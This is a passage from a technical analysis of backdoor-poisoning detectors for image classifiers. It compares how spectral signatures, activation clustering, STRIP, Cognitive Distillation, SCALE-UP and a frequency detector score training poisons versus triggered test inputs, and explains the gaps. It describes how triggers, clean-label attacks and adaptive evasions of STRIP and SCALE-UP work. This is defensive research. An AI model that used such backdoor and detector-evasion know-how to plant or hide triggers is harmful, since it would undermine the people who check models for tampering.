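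The table gives the approximate numbers of training images that spectral signatures flagged near the tipping point, calculated from Yuan and colleagues' published rates. In each case, half of the target class or slightly more was poisoned.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet-18: poisons flagged | PreAct-ResNet-18: clean images flagged | VGG-19: poisons flagged | VGG-19: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
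| LF | 2 | 1,422 | 1,425 | 0 |
| ISSBA | 1,357 | 68 | 109 | 1,314 |
| SIG | 0 | 750 | 750 | 0 |

The detector flagged almost only poisoned images or almost only clean ones, and changing the network was enough to switch between the two. The two-cluster picture predicts this near a tie, where small differences between networks determine which cluster looks unusual.

This explanation fits Huang and colleagues' results less well. Their training and test sets were both 5% poisoned, so in a dirty-label attack the poisoned share of the target class is about the same in both. The next table compares this share with the AUROC of spectral signatures, in percent. The share for traffic signs is a range because the classes vary in size from 210 to 2,250 images.

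| Attack | Poisoned share of target class | AUROC, training | AUROC, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets on CIFAR-10 | 33 | 62.9 | 45.5 |
| BadNets on GTSRB | 47–90 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| BadNets on ImageNet | 91 | 99.7 | 9.2 |
| ISSBA on ImageNet | 91 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

A share of 91% fits the reversed test score for BadNets on ImageNet but not the nearly perfect training score. It also doesn't fit either ISSBA score, since both are fairly close to guessing. Because the share is the same in the training and test sets, it cannot alone explain why the scores differ between them.

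### Reversed rankings

Against BadNets, the scores of spectral signatures fall most steeply on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, from above 99% to 9.2% and 10.7%, respectively. Both test rankings are largely reversed, and flipping them would raise the scores to 90.8% and 89.3%.

Other drops are real losses. Against the Dynamic attack on a ResNet-18, the spectral signatures detector falls from 93.4% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing, even with its scores reversed.

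To estimate how much of the drop is due to reversal, one can replace every AUROC below 50% with 100% minus that value, so that 10% becomes 90%, and average again. For the 55 models on CIFAR-10, this reduces the average drop of spectral signatures from 12.2 points to about 4.5. The average drop of activation clustering falls from 8.4 points to 3.7, largely because of the clean-label attack CL. The calculation overstates both detectors' performance because it chooses the better direction after the fact, which raises the average AUROC of even random scores above 50%.

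Many of the rankings are already reversed on the training set. At the same poisoning rate, the training AUROC of spectral signatures against BadNets on CIFAR-10 is 21.4% with a VGG-16 and 26.5% with GoogLeNet, but 67.4% with MobileNetV2 and above 99% with the two ResNets. A high training score for one network is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another, let alone on new inputs.

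Huang and colleagues attribute the method's low scores to its need to know which class is the target. A defender who doesn't know the target class has to pool the scores from all classes, and a score that is high in one class may be ordinary in another. This helps explain why the method is weak, but it applies equally to training and test data.

Pooling also shows that the extreme reversals cannot come from the target class alone. On CIFAR-10, that class holds about a tenth of the clean images. If every triggered image ranked below all the clean images in that class but above all the clean images in the other classes, the AUROC would still be about 90%. For the AUROC to fall to 10.7%, the triggered images must also rank below most clean images in the other nine classes.

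There are at least two ways this could happen:

- The clean scores could rise. Training packs the images of a class closely together in feature space, and new images of the same class are usually more spread out, so their squared distances from the mean are larger.
- The direction v could change. The two clusters add a variance of e(1 − e)D² along the line between them. If the clean test images vary more than that in some other direction, v will follow them instead. The triggered images, which resemble one another in feature space, then land near the mean and get low scores.

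The first would help to explain the ImageNet result. With a 91% share of the target class, the poisons lie only D/11 from the class mean. That could still be far enough to stand out from 199 tightly packed clean classes in training, but not from the looser classes of a test set on which the networks are 58% and 66% accurate. However, the two-cluster picture also predicts that nearly all the pairs containing a clean image from the target class would be in the wrong order, which does not fit the training AUROC of 99.7%. These pairs make up about 0.5% of the total, so that score allows at most about half of them to be in the wrong order.

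The published results don't directly test either explanation, and the 10.7% calls for some caution. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues set a threshold using clean training images. For the same ResNet-18 and attack, they report that spectral signatures flagged 93.8% of triggered test images and 79.1% of clean ones. Any single ranking that produces those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.938 × 0.209, or 19.6%. That is above 10.7%, so the two experiments must have scored or ordered the images differently.

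One possible cause is that the score may not have been squared. The sign of the direction v is arbitrary because v and −v describe the same line, so an unsquared score could flip between datasets for no meaningful reason. Huang and colleagues say they followed the official implementations, but they describe the score only as the "top right singular vector", without mentioning a square.

### What newer detectors need from the training set

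Yuan and colleagues designed their own detector for cases where poisoned and clean images have similar activations. It compares gradients instead. For an image x with label y, the activation gradient is

g(x, y) = the average over image positions of ∂f_y(x)/∂h,

where h is the activation of a chosen layer and f_y the raw score for class y. It gives the direction in which a small change in the activations would raise the score for the label most quickly. A truck with a trigger and a real bird may end up in the same region of feature space, but their gradients tend to point in different directions.

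The detector measures the angle between each image's gradient and that of a known clean image in the same class. A class whose gradients are much more dispersed than those of other classes is probably the target. Within that class, the detector takes the gradient farthest from the clean reference and computes

s(x) = (1 − cos θ_far) / [(1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_ref)],

where θ_far is the angle to that farthest gradient and θ_ref the angle to the reference. The score is 0 for an image aligned with the farthest gradient and 1 for one aligned with the reference. The detector removes images that score below 0.05, then repeats the process on the remaining ones.

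On CIFAR-10, the detector caught an average of 96.7% of the poisons from twelve attacks and flagged 0.2% of clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught 99.9% of the poisons from eight attacks. When 10% of Tiny ImageNet is poisoned and the attack has a single target class, about 95% of that class is poisoned. Activation clustering caught nothing for six of the eight attacks in this setting. The known clean image probably explains much of the difference, because it gives the detector a reference for normal images even when clean images are a small minority.

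But the defender needs at least one trusted image per class, whereas activation clustering needs none. The detector also needs the labelled training set and a model trained on it. Someone with a finished model could use the predicted label to compute a new input's gradient, but a single input has no dispersion to measure. Yuan and colleagues test the method only on training sets.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes this dependence in general terms. Most detectors for training data combine a function φ(x, y; θ), which extracts some characteristic of a labelled sample from the trained model θ, with a decision rule that the defender fits to the whole poisoned dataset. The paper criticises these detectors for relying on whatever separation the attack happens to leave between poisoned and clean samples, which can be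 weak when few samples are poisoned.

Confusion training deliberately separates poisoned samples from clean ones. The defender trains a new model on the poisoned dataset and a small set of clean images with random labels. The random labels stop the model from learning what birds and trucks look like, but leave the link between the trigger and the target class intact, so the samples whose labels the model still predicts correctly are probably poisons. Confusion training depends on the training set even more than older detectors do, because the defender has to train on the poisons again to find them.

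## Why do detectors that test one input at a time lose little?

Per-input detectors lose little because they measure how the model reacts to a trigger, and a working backdoor must produce the same reaction on new images. Unlike spectral signatures and activation clustering, they do not depend on the other samples in a class. On the ordinary dirty-label attacks of the 2023 benchmark, STRIP and Cognitive Distillation score almost the same on training poisons and triggered test inputs. When they detect a trigger poorly, they usually do so on both.

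### STRIP blends the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) exploits a weakness of strong triggers. If a trigger can make the model classify any image as a "bird", it should still do so when the rest of the image changes drastically. The detector is meant for a defender who has a trained model and some clean images but never sees the poisoned training data. Most other detectors in the benchmark were originally designed to clean a training set.

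The detector works as follows:

1. Draw N clean images at random and blend each one with the input, so that both pictures show through.
2. Run the model on every blend. For blend n, the model returns the probabilities y₁, …, y_M of the M classes.
3. Compute the entropy of those probabilities, Hₙ = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + … + y_M log₂ y_M).
4. Average over the blends, H = (1/N) · (H₁ + … + H_N), and flag the input if H is low.

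Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the classes. If the model gives "truck" and "frog" 50% each, the entropy is 1. If it gives "bird" 99% and "truck" 1%, the entropy is about 0.08. With ten classes, the maximum is 3.32.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They stamped a small square on 600 training digits and relabelled them as 7. The model's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, but it predicted 7 every time when the 8 carried the square.

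The score is described as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the model's uncertainty about each blend separately. If the model confidently classified one blend as a 5 and the next as a 3, the input would score near zero, as a triggered input does. In practice, the model tends to be unsure about blends of clean photographs. The average entropy of clean CIFAR-10 images was about 1.

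To set a threshold, the defender computes the entropy of known clean images and picks the value that only 1% of them should fall below. In one CIFAR-10 test with 100 blends per image, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was less than 10⁻⁸.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the defender has no images known to be clean, so they drew the blending images from the whole training set, including the poisoned images. At 5% poisoning, about five of every hundred blends therefore mix in an image that has a trigger. They report that this did not dramatically change STRIP's performance.

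### Cognitive Distillation looks for the pixels that matter

Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest sufficient part of an image with a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with a random colour δ. The masked image is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · δ,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The detector adjusts the mask in 100 small steps to minimise

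‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m),

where f is the model's output and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The three terms have different purposes:

- ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ keeps the output on the masked image close to the output on the original.
- α‖m‖₁ penalises every pixel that the mask keeps.
- β TV(m), the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask smooth.

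The weight α sets the penalty for each pixel the detector keeps. Huang and colleagues used α = 0.01 for the logits version on CIFAR-10. Without the smoothness term, the detector would drop a pixel if doing so changed the logits by less than 0.01 in total.

The suspicion score is the mask size ‖m‖₁, and small masks are suspicious. If the model recognises a clean truck from 400 of the image's 1,024 pixels but a triggered truck from a 3×3-pixel patch, the mask sizes would be roughly 400 and 9. At test time, a defender with some clean images can flag any input whose mask size is below μ − γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean images' mask sizes and γ controls how strict the test is.

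The random colour fixes a flaw in a simpler version, which replaced unwanted pixels with black. This barely changed dark pixels, so the mask included only the white squares of a black-and-white trigger. Because the replacement colour now changes at every step, the mask has to include the dark squares too.

### SCALE-UP brightens the image

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a detector for a defender who can only send images to a model and read the predicted labels. It multiplies all pixel values by several numbers and counts how often the prediction survives. For a set S of multipliers, the score is

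SPC(x) = (number of n in S for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / |S|,

where C(x) is the predicted label and |S| the number of multipliers. SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the detector cuts anything larger back to 1.

Take S = {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}, and suppose the model gives these predictions:

| Multiplier | A pixel of 0.15 becomes | Clean truck | Truck with trigger |
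|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.15 | truck | bird |
| 3 | 0.45 | truck | bird |
| 5 | 0.75 | ship | bird |
| 7 | 1 | airplane | bird |
| 9 | 1 | airplane | bird |
| 11 | 1 | airplane | frog |

The prediction for the clean truck stays the same after one of the five multiplications, which gives a score of 0.2, while the prediction for the triggered truck stays the same after four, which gives 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender would flag only the triggered truck.

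Multiplying pixel values even by 3 makes every pixel above a third of full brightness fully bright, so a photograph quickly loses detail. A trigger made of pure black and white squares doesn't change, because black is 0 and white is already at the maximum of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, since the method also detects patches with random pixel values and faint triggers spread over the whole image.

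Guo and colleagues also prove that a model should keep predicting the target class for scaled triggered images, but only under strong assumptions. They treat the network as a simple kernel regression, let the number of poisoned samples approach the number of clean ones, and ignore the cut-off of pixel values at 1. In their experiments, they poisoned 5% to 10% of the training data. *TED++* (2025) also lists the limited range of pixel values as a weakness of the method.

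A second version of SCALE-UP uses about 100 clean images per class to adjust the score according to the predicted class, because brightening changes predictions less often for some classes than for others. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC over six attacks only from 92.8% to 93.3%.

*BeniFul* (2024) groups STRIP and SCALE-UP as methods that rely on the consistency of repeated predictions, and counts 100 model runs per image for STRIP and 10 for SCALE-UP. Hou and colleagues' IBD-PSC also relies on this consistency, but it distorts the model instead of the image.

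### Why the same sign should appear on new inputs

In shortcut learning, as *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes it, a model relies on simple cues that happen to predict the label rather than on what the input means. Biased data can produce such cues by accident, but a backdoor attacker adds one deliberately. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, because any stronger feature would make a better trigger.

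Each of the three detectors tests a different property of this shortcut. STRIP checks whether it overrides the rest of the image, Cognitive Distillation checks whether it needs only a few pixels, and SCALE-UP checks whether it survives distortion. None of these tests needs a true label, because each compares the model's output on altered copies with its output on the original, or measures how certain the outputs are. The basic versions also don't need other samples from the same class. STRIP needs images for blending, but they can come from any class.

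In a dirty-label attack, a training poison and a triggered test input may differ only in which truck carries the trigger. If the attack succeeds on nearly all new images, the model's prediction can't depend much on that difference. STRIP makes a similar change when it blends in another photograph. Because the attacker needs the trigger to work on new images, the sign that a detector looks for in poisons is likely to appear in triggered test inputs too.

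The best evidence for this link is an experiment by Huang and colleagues with eight triggers that cover the whole image. They used Cognitive Distillation to find the important part of each trigger on training poisons, and restored the clean pixels everywhere else. This cut the triggers to about 40% of the image. They then trained models on poisons with the reduced triggers and attacked those models with the full ones. The attack success rates hardly fell, and for three attacks, including WaNet, they rose slightly. The pixels that Cognitive Distillation picked out on training poisons were therefore enough to plant a backdoor that worked on new images.

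Two other results show that the sign disappears when the trigger stops working. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed had also failed to make the model predict the target class. When Guo and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.4%, the attack success rate fell below 70%. SCALE-UP's AUROC was still above 95% on the triggered images that fooled the model, but only above 80% on all triggered images.

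Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical example of how training builds the shortcut. They study a single artificial neuron,

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c,

trained on two classes of random points, with a trigger added to some points of one class and their labels changed. The squared term lets the neuron respond to one direction u in the data. Without poisons, training sets β to zero and the neuron ignores that term. With poisons, β becomes non-zero if u overlaps with the trigger, and the neuron acts as a trigger detector. When they also trained u, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

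This detector makes attacks easier. An attacker who cuts the share of poisons by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong against a purely linear model, but only about three times as strong against one that learns the trigger direction. The theory supports the idea that models learn a general rule about the trigger. It can't show that the training-test gap is small, because it assumes unlimited training data, with poisons and triggered test points drawn from the same distribution, so the model has no individual samples to memorise.

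A particular detector may also miss a working shortcut. Gao and colleagues attacked their own method by blending poisons with clean images and giving the blends random labels. The attack still succeeded on 99.95% of triggered images, but their entropies became similar to those of clean images. A defender could still notice this attack because the entropy of clean images rose above 3. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give scaled poisons their original labels, which reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 46.7%, but a little random noise could then easily disrupt the backdoor.

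### Training and test scores for dirty-label attacks

If the shortcut account is right, per-input detectors should have almost no gap when the poisons and the test inputs differ only in the photograph behind the trigger. Five dirty-label attacks from the 2023 benchmark come close to this. The table gives the AUROC (%) of the logits version of Cognitive Distillation on CIFAR-10, averaged over five networks.

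| Attack | STRIP, training | STRIP, test | Cognitive Distillation, training | Cognitive Distillation, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.9 | 97.7 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Blend | 84.6 | 83.0 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Trojan | 91.9 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Dynamic | 91.5 | 89.8 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| WaNet | 85.0 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Average | 90.2 | 89.4 | 95.6 | 95.8 |

STRIP loses 0.7 points on average, while Cognitive Distillation gains 0.1 and its features version gains 0.7. Spectral signatures loses 14.5 points on the same five attacks.

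AUPRC gives a similar picture. STRIP falls from 47.8% to 45.1% and Cognitive Distillation from 75.5% to 75.2%.

Across the 25 combinations of attack and network, STRIP's score changes by at most 4.3 points and Cognitive Distillation's by at most 3.6, so the averages aren't small because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Scores close to 100% don't explain the small gaps either, since STRIP's scores on Blend and WaNet have plenty of room to fall.

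Cognitive Distillation's weak results on training poisons carry over to test inputs, as its strong ones do. Against BadNets, it reaches nearly 100% on three of the five networks, but with a PreAct-ResNet-101 it reaches only 74% on training poisons and 78% on test inputs. Against Blend, it does worst on GoogLeNet, with 74% and 75%. This pattern fits a detector whose score for an image depends on the shortcut the network has learned. If the score depended mainly on the individual image, there would be little reason for the results to be weak on the same networks in both cases.

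Failed attacks can explain only a small part of the remaining differences. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of A on triggered inputs that fool the model and 50% on those that don't, because they look like clean images to it. If the attack success rate is s, the overall AUROC is

s · A + (1 − s) · 50%.

Among these 25 models, WaNet on MobileNetV2 has the lowest attack success rate, 96.4%. At that rate, failed attacks would lower AUROC by 1.6 points if A = 95%. STRIP has a training AUROC of 83.4% on that model, so failed attacks would account for about 1.2 of the 4.3 points it loses.

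### A small gap does not make a good detector

A small gap means little when the training score is already close to 50%. This is the case for STRIP on triggers that restyle the whole image and on traffic signs.

| Attack | STRIP, training | STRIP, test | Cognitive Distillation, training | Cognitive Distillation, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFST | 58.1 | 58.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Nashville | 51.6 | 48.3 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
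| Smooth | 58.5 | 55.8 | 91.1 | 89.0 |
| BadNets on GTSRB | 57.3 | 59.6 | 99.3 | 99.1 |

These attacks all succeed at least 95% of the time on every network. The high scores of Cognitive Distillation show that the models leave a detectable sign, but not the one STRIP relies on. Huang and colleagues conclude that blending is vulnerable to stylised triggers. This is probably because a style consists of colours and textures across the whole picture, so mixing in an ordinary photograph weakens the style along with the content. The attack success rate on new images doesn't measure this weakening, because the attacker always presents the trigger at full strength.

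The traffic-sign result is more surprising because BadNets uses a small patch, and Gao and colleagues reported perfect separation on the same dataset with a different network and trigger. *MISA* (2021) found traffic-sign models for which no threshold could separate the entropies of clean and triggered images. Some blends no longer activated the backdoor, and the model sometimes gave a label that was neither the target nor the class of either original image.

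In the benchmark, STRIP's traffic-sign scores also vary widely between networks, from 39% to 73% on training poisons and from 41% to 76% on test inputs. The five networks rank in the same order both times, and STRIP does worse than chance on the lowest-scoring network in both cases.

A detector works if its alteration damages the image more than it damages the trigger. In Guo and colleagues' test-time experiments on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 98.9% against BadNets but 47.5% against WaNet and 49.8% against ISSBA. The basic version of SCALE-UP, which brightens the image, scored 97.1%, 91.8% and 94.5% against the same three attacks. When they replaced the brightening with random noise, SCALE-UP's average over six attacks fell from 92.8% to 72.4% and, like STRIP, it failed on WaNet and ISSBA.

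SCALE-UP can fail just as badly where brightening is the wrong alteration. *STEP* (2026) tested both detectors on an audio model for speaker recognition. STRIP's AUROC was at least 99.97% for two triggers that add a sound to the recording, while SCALE-UP's was within 0.05 points of 50% on all seven attacks. *STEP* attributes this to a mismatch with audio, since turning up the volume doesn't strengthen the trigger as brightening can in image models. Guo and colleagues also warn that SCALE-UP can fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, possibly because the model fits clean images so closely that brightening doesn't change their predictions either.

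*IDEA* (2026) reports a similar result for GUI agents, models that operate a computer through its screen. STRIP caught 93.7% of inputs with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% with any other kind of trigger. SCALE-UP flagged no inputs. Its score can take only a few values, and enough clean inputs got the highest one that no input could score above the threshold, which was set to allow 1% false alarms.

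A trigger can also work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model that labelled triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98% of the time, but did so for only 20% of triggered ships and 12% of triggered trucks. The model's response then depends on the image's content as well as the trigger, and STRIP's blending disturbs that content. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 61.7% for STRIP against such an attack and 97.1% for SCALE-UP, which alters the image without mixing in content from another class.

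## Why do clean-label attacks account for so much of the drop?

Clean-label attacks cause a large drop because their poisoned training images show the target class, while their triggered test images show other classes. During training, the image content and the trigger can both lead the model to the attacker's label. At test time the content favors a different label, so some triggers fail, and those that succeed often give detectors a weaker signal. In the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, the test images for CL, one of the two clean-label attacks, probably also lacked part of the alteration made to the poisoned training images.

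### How CL and SIG alter an image

A CL poison is a picture x of the target class with a patch and adversarial noise, the small changes that make the picture harder to classify. Tsipras and colleagues define the noisy picture as

x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, y the true class, θ the weights of a separate, already trained model and ε the largest change allowed. In their main tests ε was 300, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images, with colour values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this is a typical change of about five levels per value.

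SIG is simpler. Barni and colleagues add a signal

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

to the pixel in row i and column j, where m is the number of columns, f the number of waves across the image and Δ their height. For traffic signs they used Δ = 20 and f = 6, which gives faint vertical stripes that repeat about every five pixels of a 32-pixel image. The attacker wants the stripes to be sufficient for the target class but not necessary, so that the model still recognises birds without them.

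Two dirty-label attacks from the same benchmark are useful comparisons because their triggers look similar to those of the clean-label attacks. BadNets uses a patch, as CL does, and Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, much as SIG does with its stripes.

| Attack | Training poison | Triggered test input |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Mostly other classes, with patch | Other class, with patch |
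| CL | Target class, with noise and patch | Other class, with patch, probably without noise |
| Blend | Mostly other classes, with faint picture | Other class, with faint picture |
| SIG | Target class, with stripes | Other class, with stripes |

The next table gives each detector's AUROC on training poisons and then on triggered test inputs, in percent, averaged over five networks on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | BadNets | CL | Blend | SIG |
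|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 77.6 → 74.6 | 70.1 → 25.7 | 76.2 → 65.9 | 84.4 → 56.9 |
| STRIP | 97.9 → 97.7 | 97.3 → 96.0 | 84.6 → 83.0 | 81.7 → 57.4 |
| Cognitive Distillation, logits | 94.0 → 94.7 | 98.8 → 85.3 | 93.5 → 93.4 | 96.9 → 90.9 |
| Cognitive Distillation, features | 88.9 → 89.9 | 93.5 → 80.3 | 92.3 → 92.4 | 96.1 → 93.2 |
| Frequency | 92.3 → 91.6 | 98.9 → 91.6 | 80.7 → 79.4 | 63.0 → 56.5 |

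Every detector in the table except activation clustering loses at most about 1.5 points on either BadNets or Blend. Nearly all detectors lose several points or more on the clean-label attacks, except STRIP, which loses only 1.2 points on CL but 24 on SIG.

### A detector that does not use the attacked model

The Frequency detector can separate two possible causes of the drop, because its scores depend only on the images. It comes from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), which converts each image with the discrete cosine transform, a tool that JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes an image as a sum of cosine waves. For an image of N by N pixels with brightness x(i, j), the strength of each wave is

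F(u, v) = c(u) c(v) · Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i, j) cos[π(2i + 1)u / 2N] cos[π(2j + 1)v / 2N],

where i and j run from 0 to N − 1, and c is a scaling constant. Small values of u and v stand for gradual changes across the image, and large values for fine detail. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the gradual changes. A small patch with sharp black-and-white edges adds fine detail, and a classifier can learn to spot the difference.

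The benchmark's version of this classifier learned from traffic signs, not from the CIFAR-10 poisons, so anything the attacked model has memorised about its poisons can't affect the Frequency score. That score still falls on CL, from 98.85% to 91.59%, so the CL images themselves must differ between training and test.

The test score for BadNets is also 91.59%. The simplest explanation for the match is that both test sets contain the same photographs with the same patch and no adversarial noise. The match is unlikely to be chance, because each set has 500 triggered images, and scores on two different random samples of that size would usually differ by about a point even with the same patch.

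The absence of noise from the CL test images is an inference, because Huang and colleagues do not describe those images. It is consistent with the original attack, in which Tsipras and colleagues measured success by adding only the trigger to new images from other classes. The instructions for the benchmark's released code, *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, list the sources of the trigger patterns and the Frequency detector, but do not settle whether the CL test images carry noise. A copying error that put the BadNets figure in the CL row would produce the same table entry.

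If the inference is right, the Frequency detector's 7.3-point drop on CL has two parts. The first is the ordinary drop from training to test scores, which is 0.7 points on BadNets. The other 6.5 points are the difference between the detector's scores on CL poisons and BadNets poisons in the training set. The noise probably makes CL poisons easier to detect, and the test images don't have it.

The class of the photographs may matter too. On SIG, the Frequency score falls by 6.5 points even though the poisons contain no extra noise that the test inputs lack, so the main change is the picture under the stripes. If the target class were airplanes, many poisons would show smooth sky, where stripes stand out more than they do on a frog among leaves. Barni and colleagues found a similar effect with a gradual brightness ramp. It worked as a trigger on handwritten digits, which have a nearly uniform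 background, but was hard for a network to detect on textured traffic signs.

If the CL and BadNets test sets contain the same images, any difference in how the other detectors score them must come from the models. The logits version of Cognitive Distillation scores 94.7% on BadNets models but 85.3% on CL models, and activation clustering scores 74.6% and 25.7%. The patch also succeeds on every triggered test input for all five BadNets models, but on an average of only 86.8% for the CL models. The same patch therefore seems to be a weaker trigger in models that learned it from CL poisons.

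### How much do failed triggers explain?

Triggers often fail in clean-label attacks. When Barni and colleagues poisoned 30% of the images of one digit and used a signal of the same strength at test time, the signal worked on 49% to 73% of images of the other digits, depending on the target. Huang and colleagues note that STRIP and Cognitive Distillation both depend on the model's response, so detection could suffer when an attack barely succeeds. They make this point about attackers who deliberately weaken their triggers, not about the training-test gap, but their published figures can be used to test it.

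The formula for failed attacks from the dirty-label comparison applies here too. It averages the AUROCs on working and failed triggers, weighted by the share of each. Huang and colleagues do not report those two AUROCs separately, so we again assume that working triggers score as well as training poisons and that failed triggers score 50%. The table compares the result with the actual test scores of the logits version of Cognitive Distillation on CL, in percent.

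| Network | Triggers that work | Training AUROC | Predicted test AUROC | Actual test AUROC | Unexplained drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 93.1 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 1.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.0 | 98.9 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 6.9 |
| PreAct-ResNet-101 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 92.7 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.6 | 99.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 | 11.1 |
| Average | 86.8 | 98.8 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 7.0 |

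Under these assumptions, failed triggers account for about half of the average 13.4-point drop. Most of that share comes from GoogLeNet, where nearly half of the triggers fail.

The other half doesn't depend much on the assumption that failures score 50%. The published success rates for CL are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be if the researchers measured them on the 500 triggered images in the test set. On VGG-16, that would mean the trigger failed on eight images. Even if all eight ranked below every clean image, they would lower the AUROC by only 1.6 points, but it falls by 6.9. The 492 working triggers must therefore have an AUROC of at most 94.6%, compared with almost 100% for the training poisons.

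The same argument applies to PreAct-ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, where the working triggers can score at most 89.3% and 96.8%, respectively. For ResNet-18 the limit is 99.1%, too close to the training score to mean much. Changes in the clean images probably don't explain these losses, because Cognitive Distillation loses nothing on average against BadNets, where the clean images also change from training to test.

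On GoogLeNet, enough triggers fail to account for the whole drop, but only if the inputs carrying them scored about 26%, well below chance. Such a low score is possible because when a patch fails to turn a truck into a bird, both the patch and the truck may still affect the output. Cognitive Distillation may then have to keep more pixels than it would for an ordinary truck.

STRIP's results show that failed triggers need not score like clean images. On the same GoogLeNet, the formula predicts that STRIP's AUROC will fall from 98.8% to 76.1%, but the actual score is 94.4%. To reach that score, the failed triggers alone must have an AUROC of at least 88%. At a fixed threshold, STRIP also flagged 88.4% of the triggered inputs, although the trigger worked on only 53.6% of them. Even if it caught every working trigger, it must have flagged at least three quarters of the failed ones, compared with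 10.5% of clean images.

One possible reason is that blending hides much of the truck. In the original image, the truck affected the model's prediction more than the patch did, but a high-contrast patch may remain visible in the blends and lead the model to predict "bird" instead.

On SIG, failed triggers account for only about 1.2 of the 24.2 points that STRIP loses. They explain most of the much smaller losses that Cognitive Distillation has on some networks. For MobileNetV2, the formula predicts a test score of 91.4%, which matches the actual score. For VGG-16, it predicts 90.4%, but the actual score is 72.3%, and this network alone accounts for two thirds of Cognitive Distillation's total drop on SIG.

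### When the picture and the trigger support different classes

A trigger can work and still be weak. In a dirty-label attack, the model can fit the false labels only if the trigger outweighs the rest of the image. In SIG, a clean-label attack, a poisoned training image might show a bird with stripes added, so the bird and the stripes both support the correct label. The model can fit that label without the stripes outweighing the bird. The stripes conflict with the rest of the image only at test time, when the attacker adds them to a picture of something else, such as a truck.

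An invented example shows how this could hurt a detector without hurting the attack. Suppose the stripes raise the score for "bird" by 6 compared with other classes, and the picture itself adds 2 if it shows a bird and subtracts 2 if it shows a truck. "Bird" then leads by 8 for the poisoned training image and by 4 for the triggered truck image. The model answers "bird" in both cases, with a probability of 98% even for the truck.

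Now STRIP blends in another photograph, which subtracts a further 2 from each lead, leaving 6 for the poison and 2 for the truck. If there are only two classes, the entropies are about 0.03 for the poison and 0.53 for the truck. Blends of clean images typically have an entropy of around 1 on CIFAR-10, so the poison still stands out clearly, but the truck is much closer to the clean images, even though the attack success rate is 100% either way.

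The results for SIG fit this pattern. The table shows STRIP's scores on each network, in percent, alongside the scores expected if failed triggers were the only cause of the drop.

| Network | Triggers that work | Training AUROC | Predicted test AUROC | Actual test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 69.5 |
| PreAct-ResNet-101 | 99.8 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 67.8 |
| VGG-16 | 95.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 55.4 |
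| GoogLeNet | 94.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 47.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.8 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 47.4 |

On ResNet-18, only one trigger in 500 fails, yet STRIP loses 12 points. It loses more on networks where more triggers fail, and the losses are far larger than the failures alone can explain. Competition between the picture and the stripes would produce this result, because if the picture sometimes outweighs the stripes in a network, it probably comes close to doing so in many other images. Five networks are too few to be sure of the trend.

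Blend's trigger, like SIG's, is faint and covers the whole image, and STRIP's training scores are similar for the two attacks, at 84.6% for Blend and 81.7% for SIG. But most Blend poisons show classes other than the target, as the test inputs do, and STRIP loses only 1.5 points on Blend. A faint trigger is therefore not enough to cause the drop, although Blend's picture and SIG's stripes may also differ in how well they survive when STRIP blends the input with other images.

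The original papers contain more direct evidence that a picture's content can counteract the trigger. When Barni and colleagues made the 50 km/h speed-limit sign their target, other speed-limit signs were generally easier to attack than the remaining traffic signs. Those signs already resemble the target, so their content counteracts the trigger less.

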